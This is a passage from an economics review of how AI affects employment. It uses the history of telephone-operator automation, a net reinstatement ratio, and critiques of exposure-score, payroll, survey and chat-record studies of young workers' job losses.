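The automation of telephone exchanges is a useful test of the optimistic view because it happened long enough ago for researchers to follow both the people who lost their jobs and those who came after them. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switching in over half of the US network, one city or exchange at a time, and callers began to dial for themselves.

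*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 smaller cities that switched to dial telephone service by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. It focuses on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who held most telephone operator jobs. When a city switched, the number of these women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately, which removed about 2% of the group's jobs.

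Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators over time, using family-history records to trace women who had changed their names on marriage. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and both groups with similar women from the same neighbourhoods. For operators who were over 25 at the start, the switch lowered the chance of working at all ten years later by about 7 percentage points. Among operators of all ages who still worked, it raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

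Censuses ten years apart cannot show how long these women went without work, but a government survey from the time gives some idea. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and then earned less than before.

Young women who entered the labour market after the switch fared much better, and their employment rate did not fall. That estimate is imprecise, however, with a margin of error of about 0.84 percentage points either way. The switch eliminated jobs equal to 0.66% of the group's members, so the estimate alone cannot show that other jobs replaced any of those lost.

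The pattern of new jobs is more convincing. Among young women with jobs, the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.52 percentage points after the switch, and the share working in restaurants rose by 0.81 points. If the would-be operators had spread across other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, the increases would have been about 0.18 and 0.06 points. In an earlier version of the paper, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) also found more classified advertisements for these jobs, which suggests that employers wanted more workers and were not just absorbing people who had nowhere else to go.

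Cheaper telephone calls do not explain this recovery. Telephone rates usually went up after the switch, and dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. In the task model's terms, this was so-so automation with a tiny productivity effect, yet demand for young women's labour held up. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed such workers before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

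However, employment fell after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Job losses also seem to have outweighed job creation in manufacturing cities, where there was less demand for women office workers. The wage data are too limited to rule out a 10% change in either direction, so some of the new jobs may have paid noticeably less.

This history supports the claim that new work can replace a large occupation within a generation, but the new jobs mostly went to people other than those who had lost theirs. The comparison may also be too optimistic about AI, because telephone switching automated a single occupation while office work was expanding, whereas AI can do many office tasks at once.

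### Late creation, late recording or no creation

Official statistics can miss new work for years. New job titles reach the Census index late, and payroll surveys leave out founders and freelancers. Some figures are also published late. For example, the 2024 count of businesses without employees came out in September 2026.

Esposito and Zhang propose to track the balance between gains and losses with a net reinstatement ratio:

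Net reinstatement ratio = paid hours in additional activities ÷ paid hours displaced from established production

Both parts count from the same base year, and a ratio above 1 means that the additional activities use more paid hours than automation has removed. Suppose AI has displaced 1,000 hours and the statistics show 600 hours of new work. The recorded ratio is 0.6, and it could have any of these explanations:

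- The economy has created 1,200 hours of new work, but only half of it has reached the statistics.
- It has created 600 hours so far, and another 600 will follow as new products find customers.
- It has created 600 hours, and no more will come.

Delays in recording new work can make a small loss look much bigger. When Esposito and Zhang assumed that new work takes one to three years on average to enter the statistics, the 0.23% dip in their model appeared as a dip of 0.6% to 1.0%, and the recovery was recorded as much as five years late.

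The ratio is hard to calculate even for the past. For 1990 to 2018, Esposito and Zhang divide employment in new job titles by employment losses in shrinking occupations. The result is 1.09 if losses are measured relative to average employment growth, and 2.92 if only actual declines in employment count. Neither figure measures the hours that automation displaced. The numerator also relies on the title-share method, which overstated post-1970 new work by about 80%. The same correction here would reduce the figures to roughly 0.6 and 1.6, putting one below 1 and leaving the other above it. For AI, researchers would also have to estimate the hours people would have worked without it.

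Researchers can check whether new jobs existed before the statistics counted them. They can apply a later list of job titles to the answers workers gave years earlier, or look for the same people in tax records on self-employment. If the work was already there, the delay was in recording it. Otherwise, the jobs were created later or not at all.

To tell whether new businesses will hire later or never employ many people, researchers need to follow the same projects from registration to the first customer, the first employee and later growth, including the projects that fail. If job creation is only delayed, firms that are now only registered should eventually start hiring. If registrations keep rising for years but hiring does not, AI is creating businesses without creating many jobs. Early job losses in exposed occupations can't show which is happening, because they would appear in either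 case.

A claim that new jobs will come also needs a deadline, or no evidence could count against it. If the model's timeline starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, hired hours should recover by about late 2029 under gradual adoption. With the longest recording delay that Esposito and Zhang consider, the statistics might not show the recovery until about 2034. A shortfall in the 2028 payroll data would therefore be consistent with their account, but one that lasted into the late 2030s would contradict it.

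## What studies based on exposure scores can detect, and what newer measures add

Researchers looking for early job losses from AI usually sort occupations by exposure score and compare how employment changed in the more and less exposed groups after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This comparison can show whether employment in one group fell relative to the other, but not whether AI raised or lowered the total number of jobs.

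### Relative and total effects

In its simplest form, the comparison is a subtraction:

Estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in other occupations

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring. It also removes any effect of AI that reached both groups, such as extra spending by people whose incomes have risen.

Suppose each group starts with 100 jobs. Very different changes in total employment can then produce the same gap of five points.

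| Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Gap | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | +3% | −5 points | +0.5% |
| −5% | 0% | −5 points | −2.5% |
| +1% | +6% | −5 points | +3.5% |

Job creation through the reinstatement effect can even increase the estimated relative loss in exposed occupations. If AI creates work for electricians, who have low exposure scores, employment in the comparison group grows and the exposed occupations fall further behind.

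The estimate can also be wrong when workers move between the groups being compared. Suppose each group has 1,000 workers, and AI displaces 20 from exposed occupations who all find jobs in the other group. Exposed employment falls by 2% and other employment rises by 2%, so the gap is four percentage points, twice the displacement, although nobody is out of work. Spillovers can also shrink the gap. For example, an office that employs fewer clerks may need fewer cleaners, which reduces employment in the comparison group.

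### Whether exposure scores measure more than office work

Occupations exposed to AI have much else in common, so AI may not be the reason they fall behind. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compared three widely used scores with indices of cognitive and manual work across 773 occupations. The GPT-4 score from *GPTs are GPTs* had a correlation of 0.70 with the cognitive index and −0.83 with the manual one. The score built by Felten, Raj and Seamans had correlations of 0.85 and −0.91. Both scores rise with wages, but that relationship reverses once the analysis controls for cognitive work.

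A study that uses either score could therefore wrongly attribute to AI any setback that affected office work in general. Webb's patent-based score doesn't have this problem, because its correlation with the cognitive index is only 0.13, but Rai did not test whether Webb's score accurately measures exposure to AI.

Controlling for cognitive work only partly solves the problem, because language models mostly do cognitive work and the control may remove some of the effect researchers want to measure. Estimates with and without the control are more informative together than either is alone.

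### How job redesign biases the estimates

Employment counts by occupation also depend on how firms divide work into jobs. If a firm turns a bookkeeping clerk into a systems analyst, the number of clerks falls by one even though the person still works there.

Gans analyses the problem for wages. Most studies estimate how pay changed in exposed occupations without recording whether firms also redesigned the jobs. With two groups of jobs, the resulting error is roughly:

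Bias = extra share of exposed jobs that firms redesign × effect of redesign on pay

Suppose AI would lower pay in exposed jobs by 2% if their boundaries stayed the same, but firms redesign half of the exposed jobs and none of the unexposed ones. If they split broad jobs into specialist ones that pay 10% more, the bias is +5 points, and the study finds that exposure raised pay by 3%. If they instead merge tasks into jobs that pay 10% less, the bias is −5 points, and the study finds that exposure lowered pay by 7%.

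The bias disappears if redesign is equally common in both groups and has the same effect on pay. Otherwise, it can make exposure studies either too pessimistic or too optimistic, so researchers have to measure how firms regrouped the tasks to correct for it.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes pay for American employers. The November 2025 version reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. Experienced workers showed no similar decline. The 16% estimate controlled for shocks to each firm, so a company that cut hiring equally across all its occupations would not affect it.

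Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms present in the data every month since January 2021. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by the GPT-4 exposure score and now compares the two most exposed groups with the other three.

| Workers aged 22–25 | Share of jobs in November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Contribution to the total |
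|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57% | −11% | About −6 points |
| Three least exposed groups | 43% | +10% | About +4 points |
| All | 100% | About −2% | About −2 points |

If young people's employment in exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, it would be at 110% of its original level. Instead it is at 89%, which is 19% lower, and this shortfall is the paper's new headline figure. But total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, and employment at all ages in the sample grew by about 6%.

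The headline figures of 16% and 19% are not directly comparable, because the 19% does not adjust for shocks to firms. By the new measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has since grown by four percentage points to 19%. The adjusted estimates still point in the same direction, but they vary more with the choice of sample now that the researchers have improved their data processing.

The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Workers in exposed occupations did not leave their jobs at a higher rate, and base pay changed little. Many of those affected may therefore be people who would otherwise have been hired.

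### Interest rates, education and earlier trends

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that higher interest rates are a better explanation. They found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the employment decline that *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* initially reported had happened by June 2023. OpenAI released its business version of ChatGPT that August, so few employers could have redesigned their work around it by June.

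They also explain why a general hiring slowdown would appear to affect mainly young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, hires nobody for a year and lays nobody off. Everyone gets a year older, so the occupation no longer has any 22-year-olds, and the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older age groups stay about the same size because younger colleagues move into them. Junior and senior job advertisements in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which fits a general slowdown.

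Brynjolfsson and colleagues have fairly good answers to parts of this critique. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. The estimated decline is 18% after controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. But that sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of high rates on software companies. The researchers also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where differences in the age at which people start work matter less.

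Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. In the sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 18% relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the fall to 9%, which is only marginally significant. The data can't show which estimate is better. The 9% estimate is better if young graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their education. But if AI is replacing what people learn at university, the control removes part of AI's effect, and the 18% estimate is better.

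The gap also changed a great deal before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier gain, which was gone by late 2022. The remaining 17 points are harder to explain as a return to normal.

National surveys show a smaller decline. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a decline of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but different results for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference. The 19% figure may therefore not hold for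 all young Americans in exposed occupations.

Government employment records also show a decline, with employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries falling by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release (Tucker, 2026, *You're (not) Hired*). Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped immediately after the release, which fits an effect of AI, but such a fast drop is hard to reconcile with how long employers usually take to adopt a technology.

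Similar declines have followed recessions. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) estimated that young workers fell further behind in exposed industries than older workers did, by 17.8 log points in the recent period, 16.8 around the 2001 recession and 19.3 around the 2008–2009 recession. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs around those two recessions, but their employment seems to have held steady in the recent period.

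Payroll and government records both provide fairly strong evidence that fewer young people are now getting office jobs exposed to AI. The evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker. AI could explain why the decline continued after interest rates peaked, but so could the spread of remote work and the pandemic's effects on education.

### What studies that find no effect can rule out

Most comparisons that include workers of all ages find little effect. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. In a 2026 study, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used a measure based on actual AI use and found no significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, according to a summary on the blog readysaltedcode.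 A doubling of unemployment, as in the Great Recession, would have been visible in their data.

These results are compatible with a large effect on young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations. If AI caused the entire 19% shortfall in this exposed group, that would equal only about 1% of all jobs in the sample. Unemployment comparisons may miss the effect altogether, because someone who never gets a first job has no previous occupation and may return to study.

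Small surveys also make it hard to study young people separately. The Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey behind many of these studies, covers far fewer people than ADP's payroll data. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* explains that this limits comparisons by exposure within narrow age groups.

*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines how large an effect the studies could have missed. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had turned all that saved time into job cuts, total employment would have been only about 2% lower.

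They then reran two earlier comparisons with the Current Population Survey. During the period of one comparison, workers saved about 0.36 hours for each hour they used AI. If an occupation used AI for 10% of its hours, turning all the saved time into job cuts would lower employment by about 3.6%. The data are consistent with a fall that large, since they can't rule out one of up to 3.9%. In the other comparison, full conversion would lower employment by 3.5%, and the data can't rule out a fall of up to 4.5%.

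These studies therefore provide good evidence against mass unemployment but can't show that employers kept the jobs AI made unnecessary. The calculation assumes that AI hours rise in proportion to measured AI use in each occupation. Meng and Chen had no data detailed enough to check this, and they chose several of their methods after seeing results.

Comparing workplaces by whether they adopted AI is more direct than relying on exposure scores. Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career employment in Denmark, but Meng and Chen note that it was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged chatbots. This is evidence that AI did not cause the Danish decline, although Danish employers may have used AI differently from American ones.

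Studies of adopting firms elsewhere have found different effects on junior hiring. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found slower junior hiring in firms that adopted AI. Baird and co-authors link adoption of the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Firms choose whether to adopt, so AI may not have caused either result, but the conflicting findings make it unlikely that adoption always reduces junior hiring.

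### Surveys of which tasks people use AI for

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a national survey to measure adoption task by task. They showed workers the ten most important tasks that O*NET lists for their occupation. Workers selected those they regularly did, then those for which they used generative AI. The researchers used the answers from four rounds, between August 2025 and May 2026, to calculate an adoption rate for each task:

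Adoption rate = workers who use AI for the task ÷ workers who do the task

Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations, depending on the score, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Clerical jobs tended to have high exposure but lower adoption than expected from their scores, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Adoption was higher than expected where workers had more autonomy.

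In most occupations and tasks where people used AI, fewer than half of workers used it. Two people with the same job and exposure score can therefore have very different experiences of AI, and an occupational average does not show these differences.

Surveys like this can replace guesses about adoption with evidence, but they rely on what workers remember and are willing to say. They also miss software that does a task without the worker's involvement. Someone who says they used AI for a report may have drafted it and asked for corrections, or may have delegated nearly all of it.

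### Records of conversations with AI

Companies that provide AI have millions of records of what people ask it to do. Massenkoff and McCrory used conversations with Claude and requests from software connected to it. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task counts in their measure only if it meets two conditions:

- It appears at least 100 times in the work-related records.
- *GPTs are GPTs* gave it an exposure score of at least 0.5 in 2023.

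A task counts fully if people delegate all of it to Claude, and half if Claude assists them with it. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the estimated time each takes.

Because of the second condition, the measure partly depends on the older score. A task that the 2023 raters judged to be beyond AI counts as zero, however often people now use Claude for it. The measure could therefore miss tasks that only recent models can do, which are among the most important to track. It is also a weak independent check on the 2023 scores.

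AI may be able to do a task that has little recorded use. Lawyers, for example, may use a specialised legal product that Anthropic's records don't include. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched had any recorded use by this measure. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that because such records reflect one platform's users, they should supplement rather than replace estimates of what AI can do.

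Matching conversations to tasks causes further errors. Software that classifies chats usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it tends to assign them to generic tasks. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although O*NET lists that task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to improve a contract is drafting a legal document, but the text alone may look like editing.

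Bick and colleagues found correlations below 0.4 between their survey and the records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and between each pair of those records. They conclude that occupation measures built from chat records are probably inaccurate.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude's records to separate occupations where people mostly delegate work to AI from those where they mostly use it as an aid. An increase of one standard deviation in delegation was associated with about 10% lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds. Use as an aid had no clear association with employment in that age group and a small positive one among workers in their forties. This is some of the best evidence for an AI effect, because interest rates would not obviously produce the same pattern. But the result is also weakened by its dependence on classifications that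 may put conversations in the wrong occupation.

### Updated scores and links between occupations

Repeating a score over time can show how exposure changes as AI improves. Lund and colleagues describe an index by Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee that rates occupations against five stages of AI, from narrow machine learning to agents. Dominski and Lee compared employment in late 2022 and early 2023 with employment two years later. A 10-point increase in an occupation's exposure was associated with employment 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points lower. Most studies of the same government survey have found much smaller effects, so the choice of exposure measure may matter a great deal.

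Mouchel and colleagues' index makes such changes easier to check. Seven openly available models rate each of 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, using dated news reports and research about what AI can do. The researchers store the ratings and the evidence, so anyone can compare two editions task by task. But news coverage may exaggerate what AI can do, and a rating could change because reporting about the task improved as well as because AI did.

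Other researchers have tried to make scores more reliable by combining them. Morgan Frank and co-authors found that exposure scores often correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, with each other. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five explained 29.8% of the differences in risk between occupations. A combined score may predict risk better but still be hard to interpret, because its parts measure different things.

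The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) looks at connections between occupations instead. If AI displaces accountants, some may apply for jobs in auditing or compliance, which would increase competition for those jobs. Occupations that share many activities with highly exposed ones are therefore indirectly exposed, even if AI can do little of their work. Manual and care jobs share fewer activities with the most exposed occupations, so the ILO expects less competition for them from displaced workers.

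These links can help identify where displaced workers might go and which comparison groups they could affect. They don't show how many people will move, which depends on vacancies, pay and qualifications. For example, a bookkeeping clerk whose tasks are similar to an auditor's would still need a licence to work as an auditor.

### Which assumptions the newer measures relax

Exposure scores assume that the task list, job boundaries, output and prices stay fixed. Lund and colleagues' review, published in June 2026 by the AI company Cohere, groups newer research into five families: updated measures, combinations of scores, extensions of the task framework, measures centred on workers, and data on adoption and use. Most of them improve the evidence about AI or workers without relaxing any of those four assumptions. The table also shows whether the ILO's links between occupations relax any of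 them.

| Type of measure | What it adds | Fixed assumption it relaxes | Observes new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated scores | Changes in what AI can do | None | No |
| Combined scores | Less dependence on one method | None | No |
| Order and grouping of tasks | How firms might reorganise work | Job boundaries | No |
| Expertise of automated tasks | What the remaining work may pay | Prices, in part | No |
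| Workers' preferences and resources | Where people resist AI and who could adapt | None | No |
| Adoption surveys | Which workers use AI for listed tasks | None | No |
| Records of AI use | How people use one company's AI | None | Only before researchers sort them into listed tasks |
| Links between occupations | Where displaced workers may compete | None directly | No |

None of these measures accounts for the growth in output that can follow when AI makes a service cheaper. For example, a survey might show that every translator has adopted AI, but not whether customers now buy twice as much translation or the same amount.

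Updated scores can also make it look as if the task list has been updated when it hasn't. If researchers rate the same tasks every month, they can track improvements in AI closely and still miss a task that workers started doing last year.

People can ask AI for help with anything, so conversation records have more potential to reveal new tasks and may already contain some. Sorting each conversation into an existing O*NET task hides them. Grouping similar conversations without using O*NET could reveal new activities, although researchers would still have to find out whether anyone is paid to do them.

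Some newer measures assess how well workers could adapt, as well as how exposed their jobs are. Sam Manning and co-authors combined exposure with people's savings, age, transferable skills and ability to move. Workers in highly exposed occupations tended to be better prepared to adapt, though some groups had high exposure and few resources. This measure still relies on a fixed list of tasks, but it would help a government decide where to offer support more than a more precise exposure score would.

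### The data that would help most

The most useful addition would be a survey that asks the same workers every year how many hours they spend on each task and how many of those hours involve AI. It would also need an open question about tasks the survey doesn't list. Suppose a paralegal's document review falls from 20 hours a week to eight. A single adoption survey records only that the paralegal uses AI. Repeated data on hours could show whether the other 12 hours went to interviewing clients, checking AI output or a shorter working week. The same survey would also provide the AI hours by occupation missing from Meng and Chen's calculation.

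Workers' own job descriptions could reveal new specialties before they appear on an official list. The Census Bureau already collects such descriptions, as the studies of new work show. Researchers would need faster access to them and a consistent method for telling new activities from new names for existing ones. Following the same workers over time would also show how firms reorganise jobs, which researchers need to know to measure the bias that Gans describes.

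Time and employment data can't show whether the product improved. If a paralegal uses the hours saved by AI to make a case stronger, output per hour may appear unchanged even though the client gets a better service. Error rates, repeat purchases and independent reviews of finished work would help researchers tell whether the saved time improved the service or produced nothing customers value. They would need to collect these measures before and after adoption, including from firms that tried AI and abandoned it.

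Finally, employment records need to include new firms from the start. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* mainly uses a sample of firms that existed throughout the period, and only a small share of them have fewer than ten employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but their data may still not represent new businesses. If young people who once joined large companies now work at start-ups, part of the measured loss reflects workers changing employers. To check this, researchers would need frequent records covering all employers, with each worker's age and occupation, linked to data on founders and freelancers who are not on any payroll.
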